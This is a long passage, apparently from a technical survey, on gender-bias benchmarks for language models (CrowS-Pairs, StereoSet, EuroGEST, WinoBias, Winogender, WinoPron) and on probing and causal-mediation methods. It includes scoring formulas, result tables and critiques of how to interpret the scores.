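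The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyping sentence, and Nangia and colleagues regard 50 as ideal. A tiny preference counts as much as an overwhelming one, so fmeval also reports the average difference in log-probability.

With only 262 gender pairs, a model that chose at random would score between about 44 and 56 in 95% of tests. On the original masked-model score, BERT got 58.0 for gender, just outside that range.

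### StereoSet and its combined score

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) added a check on whether a model understands the sentences. Each of the 16,995 items offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". Mechanical Turk workers in the US wrote the items, and five others sorted each item's options into the three types. The researchers kept an item if at least three of the five agreed, as they did for 83%. About half the items are single sentences with a blank. The rest give an opening sentence and three options for the next one.

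The group stays the same in each item and the description changes, which is the reverse of CrowS-Pairs. This creates a different frequency problem. A model may give "soft" a higher probability than "determined" in a sentence about girls because it associates softness with girls, or because "soft" is more likely in that position whoever the sentence is about. The item contains no matching sentence about boys, so the score cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

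Nadeem and colleagues define three scores:

- The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotypical option to the anti-stereotypical one.
- The language modeling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one.
- The idealized context association test score (icat) combines them.

They calculate the first two for each target term, such as "girl" or "software developer", and then average over terms. The combined score is:

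icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) ÷ 50

"Min" means the smaller of the two figures, so a model loses points for preferring either stereotypes or anti-stereotypes. The formula satisfies three conditions that the researchers set in advance, each for an imaginary reference model. The table compares these with real results on the single-sentence items, across all four StereoSet domains (gender, profession, race and religion):

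| Model | Language modeling score | Stereotype score | icat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reference | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Fully stereotyped reference | any | 100 | 0 |
| Random reference | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-2 small | 91.0 | 60.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 91.8 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| XLNet-large | 74.0 | 51.8 | 71.3 |

For GPT-2, the only purely causal model in the study, Nadeem and colleagues scored sentences by their average log-probability per token. They found that this worked poorly on the two-sentence items, so they trained a separate classifier for those. The two-sentence results therefore reflect the classifier's training as well as GPT-2 itself.

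### What a score of 50 can mean

A random model and an ideal model both get a stereotype score of 50, the first because it picks the stereotypical option half the time by chance and the second because it has no consistent preference for stereotypes. The language modeling score distinguishes them, because the random model also picks an unrelated word like "fish" over a sensible one half the time. CrowS-Pairs has no unrelated option, so it lacks this check. A model with a strong general preference for one gender can also score about 50 on a balanced set of pairs.

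In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints on StereoSet and a revised CrowS-Pairs. For the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, bias scores rose most sharply in roughly the first 6.82% of pre-training, while general language ability also improved. At the very start, the model's preferences had no positive correlation with how often the stereotypical words occurred together in its training text, but from step 2,000 the correlation was consistently positive. A low bias score early in training therefore indicates that the model has learned little rather than that it is fair.

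The same problem affects attempts to remove bias. Meade and colleagues tested five methods and found that better scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs often came with worse language modeling. A method that makes a model worse at predicting English text pushes its bias score toward 50, the score that random choices would produce.

The combined icat score does not fully solve this, because a good result on one score can offset a poor result on the other. A model with perfect language modeling and a stereotype score of 65 gets an icat of 70, and so does a model with a language modeling score of 70 and no preference for stereotypes. In the table, XLNet-large has a higher icat than GPT-2 large despite being much worse at rejecting unrelated words. Reporting the two scores separately is more informative.

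### Faults in the items

Schwöbel and colleagues warn that CrowS-Pairs is noisy and that some of its pairs are low-quality or invalid, which they attribute to crowdsourcing. They cite *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 inventory of faults in fairness benchmarks by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues.

Nangia and colleagues had already found 23 pairs that do not isolate the stereotype. In one, "Women are not hunters" is paired with "Men are hunters". The sentences differ in negation as well as gender, so a preference for either reveals little about gender bias. The subtler flaw in the astrophysicist pair is that writers seldom specify that an astrophysicist is male, because readers tend to assume it. A model may therefore assign a higher probability to "female astrophysicist" for reasons that have little to do with the stereotype in the rest of the sentence, and the test would count this as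 bias.

To compare the two datasets, Nangia and colleagues took 100 random items from each and asked five new people to judge every item. The majority accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. Nangia and colleagues had an interest in the result because they created CrowS-Pairs, but even in their own dataset one item in five failed.

The ideal score is a problem for some StereoSet items. Nadeem and colleagues give the example "The chef made ___ food", where "delicious" counts as the stereotype and "disgusting" as the anti-stereotype. A good language model should prefer "delicious", since chefs usually make good food, but the scoring treats any consistent preference as bias, which they acknowledge could be a problem. Whether equal preference is the right standard for gender depends on what the score is supposed to show.

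Névéol and colleagues released a revised version of the English CrowS-Pairs in 2022, which Yahia and colleagues used. It has 320 gender pairs instead of 262, so its gender scores are not directly comparable with those from the original. StereoSet users who want to avoid faulty items still have to check for them.

### Developers' published scores

For a short time, developers reported CrowS-Pairs scores when they released large causal models. All three of the reports below came from Meta:

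| Model | Source of the score | Gender | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | *OPT*, May 2022 | 62.6 | 67.2 |
| OPT-175B | *OPT*, May 2022 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| Galactica 120B | *Galactica*, November 2022 | 51.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | *LLaMA*, February 2023 | 70.6 | 66.6 |

The first Llama model had the highest gender score of the four, although its average over all categories was slightly below GPT-3's. *LLaMA* (2023) attributes the model's biases to Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The gender scores of LLaMA-65B and GPT-3 differ by about 21 of the 262 pairs, and those of OPT-175B and GPT-3 by about eight. Galactica's score is close enough to 50 that chance could explain it.

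The scores may not be fully comparable either. *LLaMA* compared perplexities, which average over tokens, while *Galactica* (2022) compared log-likelihoods. It is also unclear which GPT-3 model was tested. *OPT* (2022) calls it Davinci, but *Galactica* lists the same gender score under text-davinci-002, a later, instruction-tuned version.

*Galactica* suggests that OPT's heavy use of text from the discussion site Reddit probably taught it more discriminatory associations. Yahia and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared 1-billion-parameter models with different training data. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but the race scores moved in opposite directions, so this was not a general improvement. They also compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, the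 number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two developers' models can arise by chance in training.

The other two families did not follow Meta's practice. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) includes a model card, a standard summary of a model's properties, in which Falcon's developers said they expected the models to "carry the stereotypes and biases commonly encountered online". They had tested only the toxicity of the training data, and noted in the card that this leaves out social bias. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B base model on two other benchmarks. BBQ consists of questions designed to expose social biases, and Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly against 51.5% for Llama 2 70B. BOLD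 measures how positive the model's writing is about different groups. Both benchmarks score what the model answers or writes rather than comparing the probabilities of paired sentences.

These reports end in January 2024, so they do not show what developers publish for later releases. Independent researchers still use sentence-probability tests, as the November 2026 study by Yahia and colleagues shows. The published scores are best treated as historical records of individual models.

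### EuroGEST and grammatical gender

English marks gender mainly on pronouns and some nouns. Many languages also mark it on adjectives and verbs, so a sentence can reveal the speaker's gender without a pronoun. In Slovak, a man says "Som emotívny" for "I am emotional" and a woman says "Som emotívna". In 2024 Pikuliak and colleagues published GEST, a set of 3,565 English sentences that are gender-neutral in English but gendered when translated into Slavic languages. Each sentence represents one of 16 stereotypes, such as that women are emotional or that men are leaders.

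Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, extended the set to English and 29 other European languages. For the 20 languages with the richest gender marking, they proceeded as follows:

1. Put each English sentence after "The man said" and after "The woman said", and translate both versions with Google Translate.
2. Discard translations that an automatic quality check rates too low.
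3. Compare the translated sentences. If they are identical, treat the sentence as neutral. If they differ by at most two letters in one word, keep them as a gendered pair. Discard the rest.

The neutral sentences need a gendered frame, such as "he said" or "she said" after "I am emotional." The dataset contains 14,538 gendered pairs and 56,497 neutral sentences. Professional translators gave sampled translations an average score of 90.8 out of 100 and agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels, though the Maltese translations were consistently worse. The two-letter rule excludes many valid pairs in Slavic languages, where a sentence often marks gender on several words.

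For each pair, Rowe and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over tokens and converted the two averages into a masculine rate between 0 and 1:

masculine rate = e^(masculine average) ÷ (e^(masculine average) + e^(feminine average))

The paper's printed formula swaps the two averages, but its definition and results match this version. Averaging keeps the rates close to 0.5. In the invented carpenter example, the male sentence has 89% of the pair's combined probability. Averaging over four tokens reduces this to a masculine rate of 0.63, and a longer sentence would bring it closer to 0.5.

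Models also tend to prefer masculine forms by default, as in the carpenter example, because these forms are more common in the training text and often need fewer tokens. A masculine rate above 0.5 therefore does not prove a stereotype, so the researchers compare stereotypes with one another. They rank all 16 by masculine rate and measure how far each is from an average over seven masculine and seven feminine stereotypes. Their overall score is the average masculine rate for masculine stereotypes divided by the average masculine rate for feminine ones, where 1 means no stereotyping.

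The overall score still depends partly on the default preference. Rates of 0.60 and 0.50 give a score of 1.20, while rates of 0.80 and 0.70 give 1.14, even though both pairs differ by 0.10. Comparisons between languages or models with very different defaults are therefore less reliable than the rankings.

Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, including versions of Llama 3 with up to 8 billion parameters. The models most strongly associated women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with strength, toughness, professionalism and leadership. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. The exceptions were the stereotypes that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. Models tended to link the sentences about sexuality with women instead, which the researchers think reflects the sexualization of women in text.

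Rowe and colleagues found that stereotyping increased with size in every model family they tested in more than one size. The clearest comparison is between five Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, where all but the three weakest stereotypes grew stronger. They attribute this to larger models being better at learning complex patterns, including stereotypes. Scores also tended to be higher in languages that a model officially supports, which fits this explanation. A small model, or one working in an unfamiliar language, may get a low score because it understands less of the sentence. On the Italian occupation test, scores rose with size in LLaMA but fell in the XGLM family, from 94.2% at 564 million parameters to 60.2% at 7.5 billion.

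Instruction tuning did not reliably reduce stereotyping in EuroGEST, and some tuned models scored higher than their base versions. Yahia and colleagues also found that overall scores stayed fairly stable through the later stages of training, with small shifts in some types of bias. Neither study found that tuning removes the associations a model learned in pre-training.

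## Pronoun resolution tests

In a test that compares whole sentences, a model's general preference for "he" can look like a stereotype or hide one. Pronoun resolution tests largely avoid this problem because the pronoun is already in the text. Each sentence mentions two people, such as a developer and a designer, and then refers to one of them as "he" or "she". The researcher checks which person the model links to the pronoun, then swaps the pronoun and checks again. If the model's answer changes, the pronoun's gender caused the change, because the rest of the sentence is the same.

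Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. Developers used to build dedicated systems for it, and in 2018 two groups of researchers published tests for gender bias in those systems, in papers with almost the same title.

### WinoBias and Winogender

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions one occupation in which most US workers are men and one in which most are women. Every sentence appears once with a male pronoun and once with a female one. There are two types, in equal numbers:

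- In Type 1 sentences, the grammar allows the pronoun to refer to either person. An example is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design."
- In Type 2 sentences, the grammar settles the matter. An invented example is "The carpenter met the nurse and then thanked her for the advice." Here "her" has to be the nurse, because a carpenter who thanked the carpenter would need "herself".

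Later researchers call Type 1 sentences ambiguous and Type 2 sentences unambiguous. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the correct answer is an occupation dominated by the pronoun's gender, and anti-stereotypical otherwise. To pass the test, a system must be equally accurate on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences within each type. All three coreference systems that Zhao and colleagues tested failed. On average, they scored 21.1 points higher on pro-stereotypical sentences on F1, a standard accuracy score.

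The stereotype labels come from 2017 US employment statistics, and each occupation is labelled by its majority gender, however small the majority. Carpenter (2% women) and secretary (95%) are clear cases, but salesperson is labelled male at 48% women and editor female at 52%. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that every occupation appears equally often in the dataset, so a weak or doubtful stereotype counts as much as a strong one.

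*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, which has only one occupation per sentence. The other person, called the "participant", is either a specific person, such as a passenger, or "someone". In the example "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she", the pronoun refers to the paramedic if the sentence ends "knew it was too late" and to the passenger if it ends "was already dead". Combining 60 occupations, two endings, two kinds of participant and three pronouns ("he", "she" and "they") gives 720 sentences.

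Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each sentence, and the majority agreed with the intended answer for 718 of the 720. People therefore find these sentences easy whatever the pronoun, but when it changed from male to female, a rule-based coreference system of the time changed its answer in 68% of cases and a neural one in 13%. All the systems did worse on what Rudinger and colleagues call "gotcha" sentences, where the pronoun's gender suggests the wrong person. In one, a librarian helps a child choose a book because "he liked to encourage reading". Most librarians are women, so the stereotype suggests that "he" is the child.

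Both groups warn that their tests can show that a system is biased but cannot show that it is free of bias.

### From a coreference system to a causal model

A coreference system marks links between words, while a causal model only predicts the next token. To use WinoBias with a causal model, a researcher has to create a context in which the next words name an occupation:

1. Give the model the whole sentence, followed by wording that an occupation would complete, such as: The word "she" refers to the
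2. Calculate the log-probability of each of the two occupations as the continuation, adding up the tokens if the occupation has more than one.
3. Record the occupation with the higher total as the model's choice.
4. Repeat with the other pronoun.

Suppose that with "she" in the sentence, "developer" gets a log-probability of −1.6 and "designer" gets −0.9, so the model picks the designer. If "developer" gets −0.8 and "designer" gets −1.5 with "he", the model picks the developer instead.

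The added wording has to come at the end because a causal model predicts each word only from the words before it. In the developer example, the words "did not like the design" help identify the person but come after the pronoun, so a test that stopped at the pronoun would leave them out.

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a variant in which the researchers add a question about which profession the pronoun refers to, then rank the professions by log-probability. The question makes the test more like ordinary prompting, so this variant is closer to the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic bias.

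Adding up log-probabilities puts long names at a disadvantage, since "construction worker" has more tokens than "guard". This matters less than in the sentence tests because the disadvantage is about the same for "he" and "she", and researchers measure the difference between the two. In an extreme case, though, a model might never choose "construction worker" with either pronoun, and the test would record no bias for that occupation even if the model strongly associated it with men.

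As with the CrowS-Pairs score, recording only the winner discards the size of the preference, so a model with a slight but consistent lean can look completely stereotyped. Rudinger and colleagues saw something like this in the 2018 systems, which never linked a female pronoun to a manager even though women made up 38.5% of US managers. Recording only the winner can also hide a bias. According to a summary on Apple's research site, a model may be about equally accurate for two groups and still be more confident about one of them. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) proposes a fairness evaluation that takes uncertainty into account, and introduces SynthBias, a set of WinoBias-style sentences generated by GPT-4o. A model is also less likely to have seen new sentences in training than those in WinoBias, which has been public since 2018.

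### Accuracy and selection bias

Mackraz and colleagues and, a year later, an overlapping team in Sivakumar and colleagues applied WinoBias to Llama, Falcon and Mistral models. They wanted to compare intrinsic bias with bias under prompting, so they needed measures that work for both. The 2025 paper defines three:

- Referent prediction accuracy is the percentage of unambiguous sentences in which the model picks the correct occupation. Ambiguous sentences do not count toward it.
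- Occupation selection bias is the percentage of male-pronoun sentences in which the model picks a given occupation, minus the percentage of female-pronoun sentences in which it does so. A positive figure means that the occupation leans male.
- Aggregate selection bias is the average size of the occupation selection biases, ignoring plus and minus signs.

Here is an example with invented counts. Suppose "carpenter" appears in 80 sentences with a male pronoun and in the same 80 with a female pronoun. The model picks the carpenter in 60 of the male versions and 28 of the female versions:

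selection bias for carpenter = 60 ÷ 80 − 28 ÷ 80 = 75% − 35% = +40%

If the model picks "nurse" in 24 of 80 male versions and 56 of 80 female versions, the selection bias for nurse is 30% − 70% = −40%. If another occupation has a selection bias of +40%, the two cancel out in a plain average, but the aggregate selection bias is 40%.

Subtracting one percentage from the other removes any general preference for an occupation, such as picking "manager" too often with both pronouns. Ignoring the signs, however, means that chance differences no longer cancel out. Each occupation appears in about 79 WinoBias sentences per pronoun, so a model that picked one of the two occupations at random in every sentence would have an aggregate selection bias of about 6%, not zero.

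### Scores for Llama, Falcon and Mistral

All four models in the 2024 paper were instruction-tuned, despite the abstract's reference to pre-trained models. Sivakumar and colleagues repeated those results in 2025 and added base versions of Mistral and Falcon, but not of Llama. The figures below are all from the intrinsic condition:

| Model | Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | Selection bias, ambiguous | Selection bias, unambiguous | Aggregate selection bias |
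|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 94.44% | 66.79% | 46.01% | 27.73% | 36.87% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 99.24% | 93.81% | 38.37% | 5.55% | 21.96% |
| Falcon 40B, tuned | 96.97% | 77.78% | 39.73% | 19.20% | 29.46% |
| Falcon 40B, base | 84.97% | 61.11% | 37.96% | 23.94% | 30.93% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, tuned | 95.96% | 73.61% | 45.72% | 22.40% | 34.06% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 92.93% | 63.38% | 52.26% | 29.62% | 40.87% |

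Every model fails the WinoBias test. The gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical accuracy is 5.4 points for Llama 3 70B, between 19 and 28 points for the other tuned models, 23.9 points for base Falcon, and 29.6 points for base Mistral. Every model is also more biased on ambiguous sentences, about 1.6 times as biased for base Falcon and nearly seven times for Llama 3 70B.

Sivakumar and colleagues report that the tuned Llama 3 70B, Falcon and Mistral models associated occupations with the same gender as the WinoBias labels, so the direction of the bias closely followed the job statistics.

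All the models were more accurate with male pronouns than with female ones, by about 15 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2 in Llama 3 70B. (The 2025 paper gives 97.61% for both pronouns in the 70B model, but the female figure is probably a misprint, since it does not fit the paper's own average. The 2024 paper gives 95.44%.) Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more text about men. Another possibility is that "she" makes the models favor female-dominated occupations more strongly than "he" makes them favor male-dominated ones, which would cause more mistakes in sentences with "she".

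### Separating bias from incompetence

Llama 3 70B has the lowest aggregate score in the table, but its stereotypes are not necessarily the weakest. In unambiguous sentences, where the grammar determines the answer, a model that follows the grammar answers correctly whatever it associates with carpenters and nurses. A weaker model guesses more often, and its guesses follow the stereotype. The score on these sentences therefore depends on both the strength of the model's associations and its ability to understand the sentence.

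Some algebra shows how close the connection is. Take a male-dominated occupation that is the correct answer in half of its unambiguous sentences, and write "pro" and "anti" for the model's accuracy on the two kinds of sentence. With "he", the model picks the occupation when it is right about a pro-stereotypical sentence or wrong about an anti-stereotypical one. With "she", it is the other way around:

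picked with "he" = ½ × pro + ½ × (100 − anti)

picked with "she" = ½ × anti + ½ × (100 − pro)

selection bias = pro − anti

On unambiguous sentences, the published selection bias figures are almost identical to the accuracy gaps. Llama 3 8B has an accuracy gap of 27.65 points and a selection bias of 27.73%, and tuned Falcon has 19.19 and 19.20. Selection bias therefore adds almost no information here beyond the accuracy gap, and the number of errors limits how large that gap can be. Llama 3 70B was right 96.5% of the time on average, so however strong its stereotypes, its gap could not have exceeded about 7 points.

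It is more informative to ask what share of a model's errors fall on anti-stereotypical sentences. If the errors had nothing to do with gender, the share would be about half. From the accuracies in the table, it works out at:

| Model | Average accuracy | Share of errors on anti-stereotypical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 96.5% | 89% |
| Falcon 40B, tuned | 87.4% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, tuned | 84.8% | 87% |
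| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 80.6% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 78.2% | 84% |
| Falcon 40B, base | 73.0% | 72% |

Llama 3 70B makes less than a fifth as many errors as Llama 3 8B, but its errors are just as one-sided. Its low selection bias on unambiguous sentences comes from better comprehension, and these figures provide no evidence that its stereotypes are weaker.

A low score can also come from very poor comprehension. A model that always picked the second person mentioned, regardless of the pronoun, would have zero selection bias and around 50% accuracy. Zero bias, like a stereotype score of 50 on StereoSet, is only a good result if the model can do the task.

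### What ambiguous sentences add

Ambiguous sentences avoid much of this problem because a model cannot resolve them through grammar alone. The larger Llama model has a smaller advantage on these sentences, with a selection bias of 38.37% compared with 46.01% for the smaller model. On unambiguous sentences, the smaller model's score is five times the larger model's.

Instruction tuning lowered Falcon's aggregate score slightly, but the improvement came entirely from unambiguous sentences, where accuracy rose by 14 points. On ambiguous sentences, its selection bias rose from 37.96% to 39.73%. Tuning seems to have made Falcon better at the task without weakening its gender associations. Mistral's selection bias fell on both types of sentence, and on ambiguous ones it fell from 52.26% to 45.72%, which is better evidence that tuning reduced the bias itself.

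However, "ambiguous" is a slightly misleading name for Type 1 sentences. Mackraz and colleagues treat either occupation as a possible answer, but Zhao and colleagues wrote each sentence with a correct answer that readers can find from their knowledge of the world. In the developer example, the designer presumably made the design, so the person who disliked it is probably the developer. A model that used this clue would choose the developer with either pronoun and show no selection bias, so part of Llama 3 70B's lower score may still come from better comprehension. Only a sentence without any clue, such as "The developer met the designer before she had lunch", would avoid the problem completely. Some later versions of these tests remove gendered vocabulary because words elsewhere in a sentence can also have gender associations.

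Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, developed a more direct way to separate bias from incompetence. It uses pairs of sentences that are identical up to the pronoun, one about the occupation and one about the participant:

1. Keep the pairs for which the model names one of the two people at all.
2. Of these, keep the pairs in which it gets both sentences right with at least one set of pronouns, such as he/him/his. This shows that it can understand the sentences.
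3. Count how often it fails on the same pair with a different set of pronouns.

The model has a positive bias between the new pronoun and the occupation if it links the two in both sentences, and a negative bias if it links the pronoun to the participant both times. Gautam and colleagues applied the method to SpanBERT, a masked model with extra training in coreference. The method needs only the model's choices, so it would work equally well for Llama or Mistral.

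Gautam and colleagues created their dataset because they found faults in Winogender. Some of its sentence pairs are not parallel. In one pair, the counselor discloses something to the patient in one sentence, and the patient discloses something to the counselor in the other, so a model has a clue to the answer before it reaches the pronoun. The 120 templates are also unbalanced, with 89 subject pronouns ("he"), 27 possessives ("his") and only four object pronouns ("him").

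WinoPron corrects the pairs and has 120 templates for each grammatical form. All nine systems tested did worse on it than on Winogender, by ten points on average, so the original sentences probably made them look more capable than they were. Object pronouns were the hardest. FLAN-T5-xl, an instruction-tuned model that is not purely causal, correctly resolved 94.3% of subject pronouns and 81.9% of object pronouns. For SpanBERT, the bias also differed between forms of the same pronoun, such as "him" and "his", so a Winogender score mostly reflects how a system handles "he" and "she".

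The new dataset also includes simpler sentences that mention only one person. If a model cannot link a pronoun to the only person mentioned, its mistakes on sentences with two people are weak evidence of bias.

### Choosing a pronoun and the Ettin comparison

Some researchers reverse the task, hiding the pronoun and checking which one the model is more likely to produce. Both "he" and "she" are acceptable in these sentences, so misunderstanding who did what does not count as an error. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) describes a version of Winogender in which models fill the gap with a masculine or feminine pronoun, and an unbiased model would produce each with equal probability. In their calibration study, Sabir and colleagues used Type 2 sentences from WinoBias in a similar way. Gemma-2-9B was again the worst calibrated and leaned strongly toward male pronouns.

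The reversed task also allowed an unusually well-controlled comparison of causal and masked models. Comparing BERT with Llama shows little about the effect of their training methods, because the models also differ in size, age and training text. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed these differences in *Seq vs Seq* by training pairs of models called Ettin. Each pair consists of a masked language model (the encoder) and a causal one (the decoder), with the same number of parameters and the same training data, up to 2 trillion tokens. The pairs range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters per model. Within a pair, the models differ only in their training objective and in whether they can use text on both sides of a word.

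Weller and colleagues wanted to compare the models on Winogender's "gotcha" sentences, but the normal task was too hard for most models of this size, so they used pronoun prediction instead, with "he", "she" and a neutral pronoun as the options. The encoders filled in a masked pronoun. For the decoders, the researchers tried each pronoun in the sentence and chose the version with the lowest perplexity. Scoring the whole sentence lets the words after the pronoun affect a decoder's choice too, so the two methods are roughly comparable.

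Both kinds of model favored male pronouns, the decoders slightly more. The encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often. Both were trained on the same text, so the difference cannot come from the data. Weller and colleagues attribute it to the masked objective, but the encoders also see text on both sides of a word, and the experiment cannot show which of the two is responsible. Either way, a gender score from a masked model is a poor estimate of the score for a causal model, even one trained on identical text.

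These results concern the models' overall preference for male pronouns, not their stereotypes about particular jobs. The sentences are evenly divided between male and female stereotypes, so a model that followed every stereotype would choose "he" and "she" equally often and appear balanced. In the Ettin decoders, the share of male pronouns fell steadily as the models grew, and female pronouns became more common. In EuroGEST, larger models stereotyped more. The results may differ because a larger model can have a weaker overall preference for "he" and still associate carpenters with men more strongly.

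## Gender in the model's internal representations

The tests described so far use only a model's output probabilities. Researchers can also examine the internal vectors the model uses to compute those probabilities, to learn where it represents gender and whether that information affects its predictions.

### Reading a hidden state

A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, as Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, set out:

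new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step processes each token separately. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 280 hidden states.

Researchers have to choose which token's vector to read. In a causal model, a token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it. In "The nurse said that she was late", the vector for "nurse" would therefore be the same if "she" were replaced with "he". In "She is a nurse", the vector for "nurse" can include information from "She".

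The last token's vector can reflect the whole text, but the model uses it to predict the next word, so it doesn't represent only the nurse. Another common choice is to average the vectors of all the tokens, but this includes early vectors computed with almost no context.

### Association tests

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It needs two sets of target words, such as female words X and male words Y, and two sets of attribute words, such as art words A and science words B. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) gives the formulas. Each target word w gets a score:

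s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose the female words average 0.06, the male words average −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The effect size is 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = 1.6, so the female words lie closer to art, relative to science, than the male words do. To check whether chance could explain the result, a researcher repeatedly splits the target words into two random groups and counts how often the difference between the groups is larger than the observed difference.

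WEAT was designed for models that give each word a single fixed vector. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) adapts it to models whose vectors depend on context. It puts each word into what *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) calls a "bleached" template, a sentence with almost no other content, such as "This is a nurse". The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Doan and colleagues also cover, uses many natural sentences for each word. It calculates an effect size for each of several random samples of these sentences and combines the results, which shows how much the association depends on context.

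### When vectors crowd together

Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread out in all directions. In many language models, they instead point in a narrow range of directions, often because a few of their numbers are very large for almost every word. Suppose two words have the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1), where the second number represents gender. Their cosine similarity is 9,999 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.9998, so the words look almost identical even though they are opposites in gender. Without the large shared number, it would be −1.

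The WEAT effect size can hide this problem. If every score s(w) shrank to a hundredth of its size, the standard deviation would shrink equally and the effect size would still be 1.6. A large effect size therefore shows that two groups of words separate consistently, but the separation may be tiny compared with everything else in the vectors. Subtracting the average vector before calculating cosines removes the part they all share, though the result then depends on which texts went into the average.

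### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as gender, from a vector. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight learned from labeled examples, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If it predicts the property accurately on new examples, the vectors contain information about that property in an easily readable form.

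Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, used probes to track gender information in a small language model as it trained on Wikipedia. The model was an LSTM, an older design that also predicts each word from the words before it. They trained the probe on the word embeddings of 82 pairs such as "son" and "daughter". Its accuracy on unseen words settled at about 93%, and a probe that used only one number from each embedding reached about 90%. That number mainly separated female words from all other words, while information about male words was spread over the rest of the embedding.

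A probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe predicted the gender of the name at the end of a message with 72% accuracy from the hidden states of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. Yet changing the name had no effect on the model's outputs.

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) tested this by removing the information. D'Souza's probe, a small neural network, distinguished stereotypical from anti-stereotypical StereoSet sentences with 80% accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B. Deleting about 5% of the numbers the probe relied on reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza set the most important ones to zero inside the model, the stereotype score across all types of bias fell only from 58.2 to 57.7. D'Souza suggests that many other parts of the model carry the same information. The probe may also have picked up on something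 the model does not use when it chooses between the sentences.

### Causal mediation analysis

To find out what a model uses, researchers can change one component and watch the output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, first did this for gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. "Causal" again means cause and effect. For a single neuron (one number in a hidden state), the procedure is:

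1. Give the model "The nurse said that" and divide the probability of "he" by that of "she". In their example this is 3.1% ÷ 22.4%, or 0.14.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man" and repeat. The ratio is now 31.5% ÷ 2.4%, or 13.1.
3. Calculate the total effect of the swap, which is 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 93.
4. Go back to the "nurse" sentence, but give the neuron the value it had in the "man" sentence. The proportional change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, for instance, the indirect effect would be 0.5.
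5. Use the "man" sentence, but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. This gives the direct effect, the part of the change that does not pass through the neuron.
6. Repeat for other neurons and sentences, and average the results.

Vig and colleagues used 2,873 sentences about 169 occupations. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

They also studied attention heads, the units within each layer that determine how much a token draws on each earlier one. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They then swapped "she" for "he". The smallest standard GPT-2 has 144 heads, and changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing them all. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. A GPT-2 with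 random weights showed no such concentration.

However, the neuron experiment measures more than stereotypes. A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that", but it should still give "he" a much higher probability than "she" after "The man said that". With the same ratio of 13.1, its total effect would be about 12. The neurons that the method finds therefore carry gender information in general, including the information a model needs to use pronouns correctly.

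The results for GPT-2 also may not apply to other models. *What Changed?* (2022) found that the most influential attention heads were in different layers depending on the model.

### Attention heads in Mistral 7B

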